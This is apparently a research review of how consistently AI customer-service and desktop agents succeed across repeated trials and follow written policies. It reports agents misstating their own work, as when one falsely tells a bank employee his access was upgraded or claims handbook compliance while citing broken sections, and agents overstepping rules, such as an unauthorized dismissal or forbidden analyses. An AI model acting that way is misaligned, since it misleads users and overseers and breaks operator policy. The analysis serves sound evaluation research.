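GPT-5.4 and GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, solved almost the same share of tasks at least once in three trials, but GPT-5.4 was more than twice as likely to solve a task in all three. Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest Claude model that Winata and colleagues tested, matched the much larger Claude Opus 4.6 in every column of the results.

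The ranking of models should carry less weight. Gemma4-31B came first, but another Gemma model played the simulated customer in every conversation, and an agent may do better with a customer from its own model family. Li and colleagues acknowledge the same possible problem in Thinkingbox-Bench, where GPT-5.4-mini plays the customer. The strict matching of tool calls may also penalise models that solve tasks in a different way.

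Winata and colleagues had a language model grade each conversation for helpfulness and coherence on a scale of 1 to 5. GPT-5.4 averaged 4.81 for helpfulness and 4.98 for coherence, although its pass^3 was only 21%. Either many failed conversations read well despite their errors, or the tool-call test rejects some good ones. In both cases, a company that judged its agent by how the conversations read would miss most of the differences in the table.

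### The Princeton study

Rabanser and colleagues studied whether agents had become more reliable as they became more accurate. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku among the oldest and GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7 among the newest. Each model ran five times on every task in two benchmarks. The first consisted of the 26 τ-bench airline tasks that had passed an outside audit. The second was GAIA, which has 165 questions that a general assistant answers by browsing the web, reading files and running code.

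Rabanser and colleagues' overall reliability score combines consistency with robustness, which is how well the agent copes with rephrased instructions, faulty tools and changed data formats, and predictability, which is how well its stated confidence matches its results. Over 24 months of releases the overall score improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. They suggest that the more structured τ-bench tasks may make consistent behaviour easier, although they say other factors may contribute.

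Outcome consistency remained low across all the models, and even the newest did not reliably improve on both benchmarks. Agents did, however, become noticeably better at estimating their average chance of success, as measured by the match between their stated confidence and actual success.

Larger models were generally better calibrated, more robust and safer than smaller ones, but often no more consistent. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models know more ways to solve a task and so vary more from run to run. On T1-Bench, Claude Haiku 4.5 matched Claude Opus 4.6 in consistency, and Qwen3.8-27B matched Kimi-K3, which fits this finding. The explanation is harder to test because small models also fail more tasks outright, which raises their consistency scores.

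GAIA sorts its questions into three levels of difficulty. Rabanser and colleagues found that consistency typically rose or fell steadily with difficulty, depending on the model. They had expected that it might be lowest on the middle level, where a model is most likely to succeed about half the time. The steady trends would occur if a strong model went from nearly always succeeding on easy questions to succeeding half the time on hard ones, while a weak model went from half the time to almost never. The number of steps and the cost also became less predictable on harder questions, and Gemini and many Claude models took more actions on them.

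Rabanser and colleagues' study has limited power to distinguish individual models on τ-bench. With five trials, a task's score on their formula can only be 0.04, 0.36 or 1, so the standard error of an average over 26 tasks can be as large as 0.09. A difference of 0.1 between two models could easily be chance. The broad finding of little progress is more reliable than any single comparison because it is based on many models and two benchmarks. The study also used only one scaffold for each benchmark, and Rabanser and colleagues say that another might give different results.

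### Whether reasoning narrowed the gap

A direct test of whether reasoning narrows the gap between an agent's average success rate and its chance of succeeding every time would run one model on the same tasks, many times each, with and without reasoning. The closest experiments mostly measure single trials.

In 2024, before reasoning models existed, Yao and colleagues gave their agents a "think" tool that let the model write down its thoughts before acting. The tool did not improve scores, and they suspected that the models had not been trained to use such a step. In a separate test, their agents wrote each action as plain text instead of using the built-in tool-calling format, and adding a line of reasoning before each action helped. Both results concern pass^1.

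Princeton's HAL team runs a leaderboard, *TAU-bench Airline*, that lists several models from 2025 at different reasoning settings. Most settings have two results, apparently from different scaffolds, and each result comes from a single run. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 56% and 44% with no reasoning setting listed, and 52% and 44% with a reasoning budget of 4,096 tokens. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 54% and 50% without the budget, and 52% and 32% with it. Claude Opus 4 scored 44% either way. Gemini 2.0 Flash improved from 22% to 28%.

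With 50 tasks and a success rate near 50%, one run has a standard error of about seven points, so most of these differences could be due to chance. The results don't indicate that a modest reasoning budget greatly changes average success on these airline tasks. The scaffold seems to matter more, since o4-mini at high reasoning effort scored 56% in one entry and 18% in the other. The leaderboard reports only average accuracy, so readers cannot tell whether the same tasks succeeded each time.

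Rabanser and colleagues included two configurations of GPT-5.2, one at medium reasoning effort, which allows a direct comparison of reasoning settings. Their main conclusion, however, is about reasoning models as a group, which were generally more reliable than other models, though their gains in reliability lagged behind their gains in accuracy. Reliability here is a combined score, so part of the advantage may come from better calibration or robustness and not from more repeatable results.

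Comparisons between reasoning and non-reasoning models also reflect other differences, such as size, training data and practice with tools. Most of the reasoning models are also newer. Reasoning models did not always have an advantage. In τ²-bench's telecom tasks, the small non-reasoning model gpt-4.1-mini had a pass^1 in the same range as the reasoning model o4-mini. When the agent controlled the phone itself and a task needed ten or more actions, gpt-4.1 did better than o4-mini.

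A model that learns to solve harder problems can easily gain more in accuracy than in consistency. If reasoning raises an agent's success rate on a group of difficult tasks from 10% to 50%, its pass^1 rises by 40 points, but its pass^8 rises only from nearly zero to 0.4%, and its outcome consistency falls from 0.64 to 0.

Nearly all of the models in Thinkingbox-Bench reason, so its results cannot be used to compare reasoning models with non-reasoning ones. The reasoning models do differ widely from each other, however. The share of tasks passed in all 20 trials was lower than pass^1 by 13 points for Astra, 19 for Claude Opus 5, 40 for GPT-5.4, 44 for Kimi-K3 and 46 for GPT-5.6 Sol. If reasoning alone closed this gap, its size should be more similar across these models.

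The claim that reasoning training narrowed the gap only a little fits the models that Rabanser and colleagues tested, up to mid-2026. It doesn't fit Astra or Claude Opus 5, which they did not test and which repeat their results far more often than other reasoning models with similar averages. The difference probably comes from how OpenAI and Anthropic built these two models, but the scores don't show whether the cause was more reasoning training, a different kind of training or something unrelated to reasoning. A narrow gap can also come with a modest average, as it does for Astra, which failed 147 tasks every time.

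## Following a written policy through a whole conversation

Repeated-trial scores measure how often an agent fails but not how the failures happen. Many failures in customer service occur because the agent skipped or misapplied a single rule during a long conversation. Some agents break the same rule on every attempt, and others only occasionally.

### What a single request demands

In one task from Thinkingbox-Bench, a car-insurance customer is seven days late with a $210 payment and asks for an extension. The agent has to find the rule on payment arrangements, which allows two arrangements in twelve months for customers in her tier, and then check her tier and past arrangements. It must also ask her for anything it still needs, such as her date of birth to confirm her identity. If the rule allows the extension, the agent gets her agreement if the policy requires it, calls the right tool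 and records what it did in a support ticket.

In the trial that Li and colleagues print, the agent did most of this correctly. It confirmed the customer's identity, looked up her history, found two earlier arrangements and noted them in the ticket. It then granted a third, although it had every fact it needed to refuse. The billing tool accepted the call, and the agent closed the ticket and told her that her account now showed three arrangements.

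Other tests from 2026 also find that agents often break rules they have already read. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) covers 1,016 violations by persistent agents in simulated workplaces. In 99.1% of these violations, the rule had appeared in a tool result. In 87 of a smaller sample of 98 violations, the agent had written the rule in its own reasoning before acting. Agents most often cited the user's goal as their reason for overriding the rule.

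In one task in *HANDBOOK.md* (2026), a benchmark of long workplace rulebooks, a vice president orders the immediate dismissal of an employee. The handbook requires written authorization from one of two named people, and the vice president is neither. A model at its highest reasoning setting searched for the authorization, found none and went ahead with the dismissal.

Agents also act too early. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents, has a grading rule that telling callers what the agent has done does not count as getting their confirmation beforehand. *MANTRA* (2026) ran six models five times on each of 285 policy tasks and counted how often they changed records too early. None of the six reached very high procedural compliance. One version of Qwen3.6 never changed records too early in the airline and shop tasks, which may explain why it did best on them.

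### Small errors over many steps

Suppose each action in a Thinkingbox-Bench task gives the agent three chances to go wrong, by misapplying the rule, skipping a confirmation or entering a wrong detail. That makes about 13 chances in an average shop task and 26 in an average hotel task. An agent that avoids each error 99% of the time, independently, would complete 88% of shop conversations and 77% of hotel conversations. Its chance of eight successes in a row would be 35% in the shop and 12% in the hotel.

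In tests by Winata and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 made 95% of the tool calls in the reference solutions and reproduced the exact output of 79% of the reference calls somewhere in the conversation. Yet its pass^3 was only 34%, because one missing output fails the whole conversation. If a conversation needed four such outputs and the agent obtained each independently 79% of the time, it would pass 39% of single trials.

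Without assuming that errors are independent, the chance of getting every step right is at least 1 minus the sum of the error rates and at most 1 minus the largest of them. For 26 steps with a 1% error rate each, the range is 74% to 99%. Assuming independence gives 77%, which is near the bottom of the range. An agent whose mistakes cluster in a few conversations will complete more than 77% of its conversations without an error. Some clustering is likely, because one error often causes the next, as when an agent identifies the wrong order and then refunds the wrong item.

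Agents can also repair their mistakes. In Li and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4 averaged almost two tool errors per trial and still passed 65% of trials, so it presumably recovered from many of those errors. The error rate per step is therefore a poor predictor of the final result unless it counts only uncorrected errors.

### Rules the tool enforces and rules only the agent can enforce

Some tools enforce a rule themselves. If an agent tries to give an employee access to an application the employee can already use, the tool refuses and returns an error, which alerts the agent to the problem. Other tools carry out any well-formed request, as the billing tool did with the third payment arrangement, so only the agent's judgement can prevent a violation.

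A tool cannot easily enforce rules about the conversation. A tool that changes a flight, for example, receives a reservation code and a new flight number, but not whether the customer agreed to the change. *PROBE* (2026), which describes a system for auditing agents, gives the example of an airline agent that quotes an itinerary without disclosing the fare class and refund terms. The wording is harmless and the booking may be correct, but the agent has broken the rule requiring it to disclose them.

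The final-state check can miss such violations, as Yao and colleagues acknowledged. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) includes an audit of 1,368 shop trials from τ²-bench for two rules that the benchmark does not score. In three trials, the agent changed the items in an order and, in a later turn, the delivery address. The policy forbids making the changes in that order, but the tools allowed it and all three trials passed. In two more passing trials, the agent changed an address without first asking for confirmation. These are small numbers, but the audit covered only two rules.

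Results are much worse when a test covers the whole procedure. *PolicyGuide* (2026) uses a checklist that two of its authors wrote from the telecom policy of τ²-bench. It covers identifying the customer, diagnosing the fault before trying a fix, getting consent, making corrections in the right order and checking the result. A plain agent that alternates reasoning with tool calls passed both the benchmark's outcome test and every item on the checklist in only 17.5% of 160 trials. The remaining trials include some with a wrong outcome, so the figure does not show how many trials that passed the outcome test broke a rule.

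Stricter checks can also report false violations. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) describes AgentPex, a program that extracts rules from an agent's instructions and checks the trial against them. It gave 85 points out of 100 to an airline trial with a perfect τ²-bench score. One violation it reported was that the agent had not looked up the customer and reservation again after a cancellation. That step came from AgentPex's own predicted plan, and an airline might reasonably consider it unnecessary.

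### An employee asks for higher Admin Panel access

Li and colleagues print a failed trial in which the agent received a clear error from a tool and still reported success. Daniel Wright, a bank employee, asks the help desk to upgrade his access to the Admin Panel, one of the bank's internal applications.

The agent starts by searching the policy, which lists permission to edit non-personal data in the Admin Panel as standard for second-tier customer support staff. Under the policy, the agent must also check the employee's existing access and, if the requested level is different, treat the request as a new access request. The agent asks Daniel for his email address, current access level and business reason. He replies that he has read-only access and believes he should now be able to make changes because he was recently promoted to Lead.

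Next, the agent checks the staff directory, which lists Daniel as an active employee and a Customer Support Lead. The access system confirms that he has read-only access to the Admin Panel. The agent then requests the higher level for him, but the access system returns an error because he already has access to the application.

The error does not mean that Daniel has the access he wants. The tool allows one assignment per application, and his read-only assignment blocks a new one. The agent should have revoked it, granted the higher level, checked that the change had worked and recorded it in a support ticket. It did none of this, but told Daniel that he qualified for the higher level and that it had updated his access, then ended the conversation.

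The final-state check showed that both the new access record and the support ticket that should have documented the change were missing. Daniel would have left the conversation believing he could edit records, and the help desk would have had no ticket showing that anything had gone wrong.

The first attempt to grant access was reasonable, since the policy said to handle the upgrade as a new request. The agent's mistakes were ignoring the error and reporting a change it had not made. Li and colleagues print only this one trial of the task, so the example does not show whether the agent would recover on another attempt.

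### What failed trials have in common

Li and colleagues sorted the failed trials of 14 models into four categories. On average, 79.9% were tool usage failures, in which the agent did not recover from a tool error, an unmet precondition or an unsuccessful search. In 10.3%, the agent's change went through but left the records wrong, as with the payment extension. In 7.0%, the agent gave the user an incomplete answer or ended too early, and in 2.9% it never made a change that the task needed.

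The 79.9% figure probably overstates how often tool errors cause failure. The sorting program checks for an unrecovered tool error first and assigns each failed trial to the first category that fits, so a trial with both a tool error and an unrelated policy mistake counts only under tool usage. Li and colleagues describe the categories as observable signs and do not claim that they identify unique causes. The shares also vary by business. In car insurance, 51.3% of failures fell under tool usage and 29.9% under wrong changes, the highest share of wrong changes of the five businesses.

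A separate analysis examined how 79,853 failed trials from 12 models ended. In 84.9%, the agent closed the conversation as if it had finished, with a final message and no open question. In 80.9%, it had also called at least one tool that changes records. In 67.2%, both were true and the last tool response contained no explicit error. A company that checked only for an error in the last tool response would catch trials like Daniel's, which make up about 14% of the failures, but two thirds of all failures would still look like completed work.

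In the database comparison, 43.3% of failed trials had unintended extra changes and 25.4% had missing changes. An extra change can be worse than no action, because someone has to find it and undo it.

*CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) tests agents on customer-management software and separates forbidden actions from missing work. In 2,640 trials on tasks with explicit prohibitions, the agents avoided everything forbidden in 91.2% but completed the whole task in 66.8%. In 73.5% of the 876 failed trials, the agent broke no prohibition but fell short elsewhere. This is consistent with the unintended changes in Thinkingbox-Bench, because an agent can add a wrong record without breaking an explicit prohibition.

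In nearly every failed trial in HANDBOOK.md, the agent ended by confidently stating that it had followed the handbook, often citing the sections it had broken. Daniel's agent made a similar claim when it told him that he now had access.

### How serious the violations are

Rabanser and colleagues examined how severe the rule violations were on the 26 airline tasks they trust. They had a language model read each complete trial and check whether the agent avoided unauthorized changes, charged and refunded the correct amounts, verified the customer's identity and resisted attempts to get around the policy.

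Incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation across all the models. Rabanser and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of exact arithmetic in transactions. The newest models broke the fewest rules, and most violations were of low or moderate severity. Serious violations, such as exposing a customer's data without authorization, were rare.

Rabanser and colleagues calculate a safety score by multiplying the share of tasks with a violation by the average severity of the worst violation in each of those tasks, then subtracting the result from 1. A low-severity violation counts as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a high one as 1. An agent that commits a low-severity violation in 20% of tasks therefore scores 0.95, the same as one that commits a high-severity violation in 5%. A business would probably prefer the first agent, so the two parts matter more than the combined score.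 The paper reports both parts and leaves safety out of its overall reliability score, so that good average behaviour cannot hide rare, severe violations.

The analysis depends on a language model's judgement, which Rabanser and colleagues list as a limitation. They also report the average number of violations per run, which does not show whether an agent breaks the same rule on the same task each time.

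### A decision that agents get wrong almost every time

Most agents fail to follow certain rules on nearly every attempt. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 agents three attempts at each of 97 tasks based on factory quality control. The agent analyses data in stages, and each stage has a condition that must hold before the next one makes sense. For example, an engineer should not calculate how well a process meets its specification if a control chart shows that the process is unstable. In 48 tasks the conditions hold and the agent should carry on to the end. In 18 it should switch to a different analysis, and in 31 it should stop.

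Most tasks come in matched versions that differ only in their data. In one task, inspectors judge circuit boards by eye, and a first study finds that they disagree too much with an agreed answer key. The factory rewrites its criteria and repeats the study, which must show agreement of at least 0.60 on a scale where 1 is perfect. When the second study gives 0.94, GPT-6 Astra correctly continues. When it gives 0.55, the agent should stop and recommend inspection with an instrument. Astra wrote that the study had failed, but it still requested the production data and ran four more analyses, which it labelled as not certifying the process.

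At the matched points, the agents chose correctly in 92% of cases where they should have continued and 19% of cases where they should have stopped or diverted. In 174 of the errors, the agent correctly calculated the failing result, then ran the analysis that the result ruled out.

The scoring is strict, because running a forbidden analysis counts as an error even if the report withholds the result. Quality experts read a sample of the reports and judged that the agent had acted on invalid evidence in 47% of the cases where it should have stopped or diverted. This error rate is much lower than the one from the strict scoring, but still serious.

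Across all 97 tasks, pass@3 ranged from 23% to 37% and pass^3 from 10% to 29%. Even the best agent failed 63% of the tasks on all three attempts. On the 18 tasks that called for a different analysis, pass^3 was zero for 11 of the 13 agents, and the best agent completed two tasks in all three attempts. Agents with a pass^3 of zero could still have succeeded occasionally, but the first attempts suggest that this was rare. Only 6 of 234 succeeded, and ten agents had no successful first attempt.

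### Rules broken every time and rules broken sometimes

An agent that breaks a rule on every attempt may not understand it, or may give it too little weight against finishing the job. Rerunning the agent or taking a vote among several runs will usually repeat the mistake. The company has to change the instructions, improve the model, enforce the rule in software or send those requests to staff.

When Peng and colleagues told the agents that stopping for a good reason counted as finishing the task, Astra's accuracy on decisions to stop or divert rose from 23% to 79%, but its accuracy on decisions to continue fell from 82% to 67%. The other 12 agents stayed below 50% on decisions to stop or divert. In a later experiment on 32 tasks, stating the rules themselves raised DeepSeek-v4-pro's accuracy on decisions to stop or divert by 25 points, to 44%, without noticeably hurting its decisions to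 continue. The same instruction lowered Astra's accuracy on decisions to continue by 42 points.

A test of such a fix therefore needs both tasks where the agent should act and tasks where it should refuse. *PolicyGuard* (2026) divides the 50 airline tasks into 24 that require refusal and 26 that require action, and runs each four times. An agent that refused every customer could consistently pass up to 48% of these tasks.

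A company has more options when an agent breaks a rule only sometimes. The agent has shown that it can follow the rule, so the company needs to catch violations before they take effect or make them rarer. In one scenario in *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), the agent must offer a dissatisfied customer a service credit and may give a refund only if the customer declines the credit. Researchers tested three ways of organising the agent's tools, with 30 trials of each. The agents retrieved the policy in all 90 trials but recorded the credit step in only 20, 14 and 20 of the 30 trials for each setup. They avoided a premature refund more often, in 30, 26 and 29 trials.

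One procedure can contain a rule that agents almost always follow and another that they skip a third of the time or more. If an agent had a two-thirds chance of recording the credit in each independent trial, it would record it in all of eight trials only 4% of the time. A pass or fail for the whole conversation does not show which rule caused the failures, so a tester has to check each rule separately in every trial.

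Three trials are too few to reliably distinguish an agent that can never follow a rule from one that sometimes does, because an agent that breaks a rule 90% of the time will usually break it in all three.

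## Agent, simulated user and environment as sources of variation

An agent may record a service credit in one trial and skip it in the next, even though the task, policy document and starting database are identical. The difference may come from the agent's computation, the simulated user's messages, or the tools and grading. The remedy depends on the source. A company can change how its agent chooses tokens, but it cannot make its customers phrase their requests uniformly, and a wrong answer key has to be corrected in the benchmark.

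### Randomness inside the agent

Li and colleagues ran nearly all their agents at temperature 1. Suppose that after a tool returns an error, the model assigns a 90% probability to a token that starts another look-up and 10% to one that starts a closing message. At temperature 1, the agent stops too early in 10% of trials. At 0.5, the probabilities become proportional to the squares of their original values, and it stops too early in 1.2% of trials. At 0, it never does.

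The lower temperature helps here only because the better choice was already more likely. If the model gave the right step a 40% chance and a wrong one 60%, temperature 0 would make the agent choose the wrong step every time, which would raise its outcome consistency on that task from 0.04 to 1 but lower its success rate from 40% to zero.

Rabanser and colleagues chose temperature 0 so that sampling could not explain the variation they measured. They acknowledge that this may make some agents look more reliable than they would be at the higher temperature at which they are most accurate. Because the settings differ, their consistency scores are not directly comparable with those calculated from the Thinkingbox-Bench results.

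Trials can still differ at temperature 0. Computers round after each arithmetic operation, so the order of additions can change the last digit of a sum. In standard double precision, 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001 if the computer adds the first two numbers first, and 0.6 if it adds the last two first. Computing a token's score takes a very large number of such operations, many in parallel. Servers also process requests from different customers together in batches, and the batch size, which depends on how busy the server is, can change how the chip groups the additions. Rabanser and colleagues, citing work from the company Thinking Machines Lab, name rounding order, batch size and the scheduling of parallel operations as sources of the remaining variation.

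These rounding differences matter only when two tokens have almost equal scores, because a change in the last digit can then swap their order. But a trial contains thousands of tokens, and a single swap changes the input for every later token. If one token in 10,000 were close enough to swap, a trial of 5,000 tokens would have a 39% chance of diverging somewhere. Most divergences would change only a phrase. But Barres and colleagues also set the temperature to 0, and the pass^k of Claude 3.7 Sonnet still fell as k grew, so at least some divergences changed the result.

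Reasoning models add to this variation, since their providers often do not let users set the temperature. The chain of thought is usually much longer than the message that follows it, so trials have more places to diverge, and the customer cannot see where they did. An agent may send the same first reply in two trials after forming different private plans, and the trials may only differ visibly several steps later.

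### What the simulated user contributes

Each task in Thinkingbox-Bench has a fixed opening message, which the program sends word for word in every trial. GPT-5.4-mini writes the customer's later messages at temperature 0.3, using a list of facts the customer may reveal. It is instructed to answer only what the agent asks, to copy names, numbers and dates exactly, and to reply "I don't know" if it can't answer any of the agent's questions. In one shop task, the list holds the customer's name, email address and reasons for wanting a paid membership, and the agent gets the email address only if it asks for it.

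This design limits how much variation the customer can add. In 5,843 of the 15,000 conversations Li and colleagues sampled, the customer wrote nothing after the opening message, so the customer's wording could not have caused differences between those trials. In the other 9,157, both the customer's phrasing and the agent's behaviour differ across the 20 trials of a task. Their pass^20 scores therefore measure success over a range of conversations about the same request.

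A simulated user can also invent facts. Li and colleagues audited 19,390 follow-up messages from simulated users for claims that neither the task's facts nor the earlier conversation supported. They counted a claim if it contradicted the evidence or could change something important, such as the customer's identity, the record the agent should edit or the agent's next step. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 judged each message separately, then debated their disagreements for up to five rounds. The models flagged 1,227 messages, or 6.3%. About one in ten conversations with a follow-up message contained at least one flag.

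Two people then checked 60 flagged and 60 unflagged messages without knowing which were which. Both agreed with all 60 unflagged labels, but one confirmed only 32 of the flags and the other 30. If the sample is typical, the true rate is nearer 3% than 6%. However, the method misses some problems because it counts a false detail as supported if the customer is repeating an invention from an earlier message or accepting the agent's suggestion.

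The flagged share varied widely between agents, from 0.4% in conversations with Qwen3.6-27B to 1.7% with Claude Opus 5, 10.4% with GPT-5.4 and 23.9% with GPT-5.2, although the same model with the same instructions played the customer each time. GPT-5.2 and Mistral-Large-3 together accounted for half of all the flags. One possible reason is that some agents ask for details that the task does not supply, and the simulated user makes them up. People did not check the rates for individual agents, so part of the spread may come from the judges. The audit left out GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3, so it cannot show whether the simulated user contributed to the difference in consistency between them.

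Barres and colleagues had people read whole conversations in which GPT-4.1 played both the agent and the customer. Two annotators checked each conversation for any departure from the customer's instructions, which is a broader test than looking for invented facts.

| Business | Conversations | With any user error | With an error that made the task impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 100 | 47% | 13% |
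| Shop | 50 | 40% | 12% |
| Telecom | 50 | 16% | 6% |

If the simulated customer makes 13% of airline conversations impossible to complete, a perfect agent can pass only 87% of single trials. If those errors are also independent and equally likely on every task, the agent's pass^8 cannot exceed 33%. A higher pass^8 would require the errors to be concentrated in fewer tasks. The telecom customer makes fewer errors because it can operate a simulated phone. When the agent asks about the signal, the customer calls a tool and reports the result, so it has less to remember and fewer chances to improvise.

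Real customers vary more than these simulated ones. Li and colleagues note that their simulated customer never misremembers a detail, changes its goal or becomes uncooperative. Both audits compare the simulated user with its instructions, not with people who contact a real help desk, so the effect of replacing it with real customers is unknown.

Barres and colleagues varied the simulated customer in telecom tasks. One was a 41-year-old office administrator who is comfortable with a phone, and another was a 64-year-old retired librarian who finds technical terms confusing and gets flustered. Agents tended to do better with the administrator than with the librarian. They did no better, and sometimes worse, when the customer had no description. But each of the 114 tasks was randomly assigned only one of these three settings, so chance differences in task difficulty could account for some of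 the gap.

The effect of having a customer is easier to measure, because GPT-4.1 and o4-mini also did the telecom repairs by operating the phone themselves, and did much better. The gap was largest on short repairs, at 30 to 40 points, and under 20 points on long ones, where the agents often failed even when working alone. In a third version, Barres and colleagues gave the agent the correct sequence of steps, so it only had to guide the customer. Both models improved, o4-mini more than GPT-4.1, so working out the repair was also part of the difficulty. A more detailed policy, with a workflow for each kind of fault, helped slightly in the first two versions but lowered scores when the agent already had the correct steps, perhaps because two sets of directions confused it.

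These experiments show how much harder a conversation makes the task, not how much the customer varies between trials. An agent could do worse with a customer because it consistently fails to explain one repair. Separating the two effects would require pass^k for the version without a customer, but the ablation reports only pass^1.

### Tools, leftover records and answer keys

In ordinary use, tools may time out, reject calls when too many arrive at once, return only part of their data, or rename fields after an update. Gupta injected such faults into 20 tasks and ran each setting twice. An agent that alternates reasoning with tool calls recovered from 38 of 47 faults, while one that also reflects on its failures and tries again recovered from 35 of 52. The faults lowered success by 7.5 points for the first agent and 10 points for the second.

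Rewording the tasks lowered the success rate by about as much. Gupta swapped in synonyms, reordered the requirements, and added distractions and mid-task corrections. Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded in 96.9% of trials with the original wording and 88.1% with the heaviest rewording. Each level had 160 trials over the same 20 tasks, so failures rose from 5 to 19, and two or three tasks could account for much of the difference.

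The larger test by Rabanser and colleagues suggests that wording matters more than tool faults. They injected faults with a probability of 0.2, and separately changed the names and formats that the tools use. Most models kept nearly all their accuracy in both tests. Results varied much more between models when GPT-4o paraphrased each task five times, and the newest models generally did a little better. The score is average accuracy under the change divided by average accuracy without it, capped at 1. An agent that solved ten new tasks after a paraphrase but failed ten it had solved before would get a perfect score, so the measure probably understates how often wording changes an outcome.

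Records left by an earlier trial can cause later trials to fail or pass falsely. If the first trial cancels the wrong booking and the program does not restore the database, every later trial may fail, and the agent will look consistently incapable. If the first trial cancels the right booking, an agent that does nothing in the second may pass. Li and colleagues guard against this by using isolated sessions, and they also check that their grading program rejects an agent that does nothing. In coding tests, the memory and time allowed to each trial also affect the results.

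A wrong answer key can make a sound agent appear to fail consistently, while an ambiguous task can make it appear inconsistent, because the agent may choose the expected interpretation in some trials and a reasonable alternative in others. The audit of τ-bench's airline tasks found both problems.

Rabanser and colleagues compared scores on all 50 tasks with scores on the 26 that passed the audit. On the audited tasks, the models' accuracy was generally considerably higher, and safety and predictability scores improved for almost all of them. Calibration improved most, since an agent that is confident in a correct answer is no longer penalized when the answer key is wrong. Consistency did not reliably improve.

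Removing faulty tasks from a benchmark can raise or lower an agent's outcome consistency, depending on the fault. Suppose an agent passes 80% of its trials on each of the 26 sound tasks and always fails the other 24 because their answer keys are wrong. On the full set, its pass^1 is 42% and its outcome consistency is 0.67. On the sound tasks alone, pass^1 rises to 80% but outcome consistency falls to 0.36. If the 24 tasks were ambiguous instead, and the agent passed half of its trials on each, removing them would raise outcome consistency from 0.19 to 0.36. Real benchmarks contain both kinds of fault, so the changes can cancel.

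### Dividing the variance

A tester can measure how much the user's wording contributes to the variation by writing several fixed scripts for the same customer request and running the agent several times on each. Suppose the agent runs five times on each of four scripts and succeeds in 100%, 100%, 40% and 60% of the runs. The overall success rate is 75%, so the variance of a single pass-or-fail result is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875.

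The law of total variance divides this figure into two parts:

Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | S]) + E[Var(Y | S)]

Y is the result of a trial (1 for success, 0 for failure) and S is the script. The first part is the variance of the four success rates around their mean, (0.25² + 0.25² + 0.35² + 0.15²)/4 = 0.0675. The second is the average of p(1 − p) within each script, (0 + 0 + 0.24 + 0.24)/4 = 0.12. So 36% of the variance is between scripts, and 64% is between runs that used identical wording.

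With so few runs, 36% is an overestimate. Even if the script made no difference, about 16% of the variance would fall between four groups of five runs by chance. The standard correction, which compares the spread between groups with the spread expected by chance, lowers the share to 29%. The F statistic is 3.0, just below the 3.24 needed for significance at the 5% level, so the tester would want more runs before rewriting the agent's instructions to cope with scripts 3 and 4.

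The split also changes what pass^k means. If each of eight trials uses a script chosen at random, the chance that all eight succeed is 0.75^8, or 10%. If one customer uses the same script all eight times, the chance averages 50%, because scripts 1 and 2 never fail. An agent can therefore be reliable for only some customers, and a benchmark that mixes scripts within each task reports only the 10%.

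The tester can include the environment by using a crossed design, which combines every script with every condition. In the next table, the same four scripts run under two conditions, one with ordinary tools and one with a tool that times out on its first call, again with five runs in each cell.

| Script | Ordinary tools | Tool times out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 100% | 20% |
| 3 | 40% | 40% |
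| 4 | 60% | 40% |

The overall success rate is 62.5% and the variance is 0.234. Differences between the scripts' averages account for 22% of the variance, and the difference between the two tool conditions accounts for 7%. Another 11% is interaction, meaning the effect of the timeout depends on the script. Most of the interaction comes from script 2, which is reliable unless the tool times out. The remaining 60% is variation between runs with the same script and the same tools. If the tester had run scripts 1 and 2 only with ordinary tools and scripts 3 and 4 only with the timeout, the effect of the script could not be separated from the effect of the timeout.

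Fixed scripts work because the agent can't change them, whereas a live or simulated customer reacts to what the agent says. If the agent asks Daniel Wright, the bank employee, for his email address and his reason for wanting more access in one trial, he gives both. If it asks only for the address in another, the reason may never come up. The agent caused this difference in the customer's messages, so a tester would be wrong to attribute all variation in them to the customer. Fixing the simulated user's random seed doesn't solve this, because the simulated user's input includes the agent's messages, which have changed. The wide range of flag rates in the audit by Li and colleagues may be an example, as the simulated user was the same for every agent.

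A crossed design can separate only the effects of what the tester sets before the trial begins, such as the opening message, the facts given to the customer, the persona and the schedule of tool faults. What happens later depends on both the agent and the customer. A tester can also save a conversation and its database at a chosen point, then run the agent's next step many times from there. This measures how much the agent varies given that history, though the result may differ at another point in the conversation.

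### Changing one source at a time on a desktop computer

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues measured how repeated success changed when they altered one source of variation at a time. They used OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday desktop computer tasks such as editing a spreadsheet or changing a setting. GPT-5, running in the Agent S3 scaffold, solved about 78% of tasks at least once in ten attempts (pass@10) and about 36% in all ten (pass^10). It therefore had mixed results on around four tasks in ten.

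In one experiment, three small open models ran at temperature 0 to remove the agent's randomness, on a server set up so that batch size could not affect the results. The share of tasks solved in all three trials rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS-1.5. It fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for Qwen3-VL-8B, so always taking the most likely token apparently worked worse than sampling for this model.

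A fully deterministic agent that saw identical screens in every trial would get the same result each time, so its pass^3 would equal its pass^1. The gap between pass^1 and pass^3 was 10 to 11 points with sampling and 8 to 13 points without it. The remaining variation probably came from the desktop, such as pages loading at different speeds, or from parts of the scaffold that were still random. Having the agent write one plan in advance and follow it in every trial did not close the gap either. It removed the loss for Qwen3-VL-8B, helped OpenCUA slightly more than deterministic decoding alone, and reduced the gain for UI-TARS-1.5.

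The other experiments used three stronger models. The table shows the change in pass^3 in percentage points. An asterisk marks a statistically significant net change in the number of tasks solved in all three trials.

| Change | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different desktop appearance | −3.8 | −5.5* | −0.2 |
| Clarified instructions | +12.2* | +6.1* | +2.5 |
| Up to five retries, told only that the attempt failed | +10.3* | +5.6* | +13.9* |
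| Up to five retries, told what was wrong | +17.8* | +9.4* | +27.7* |
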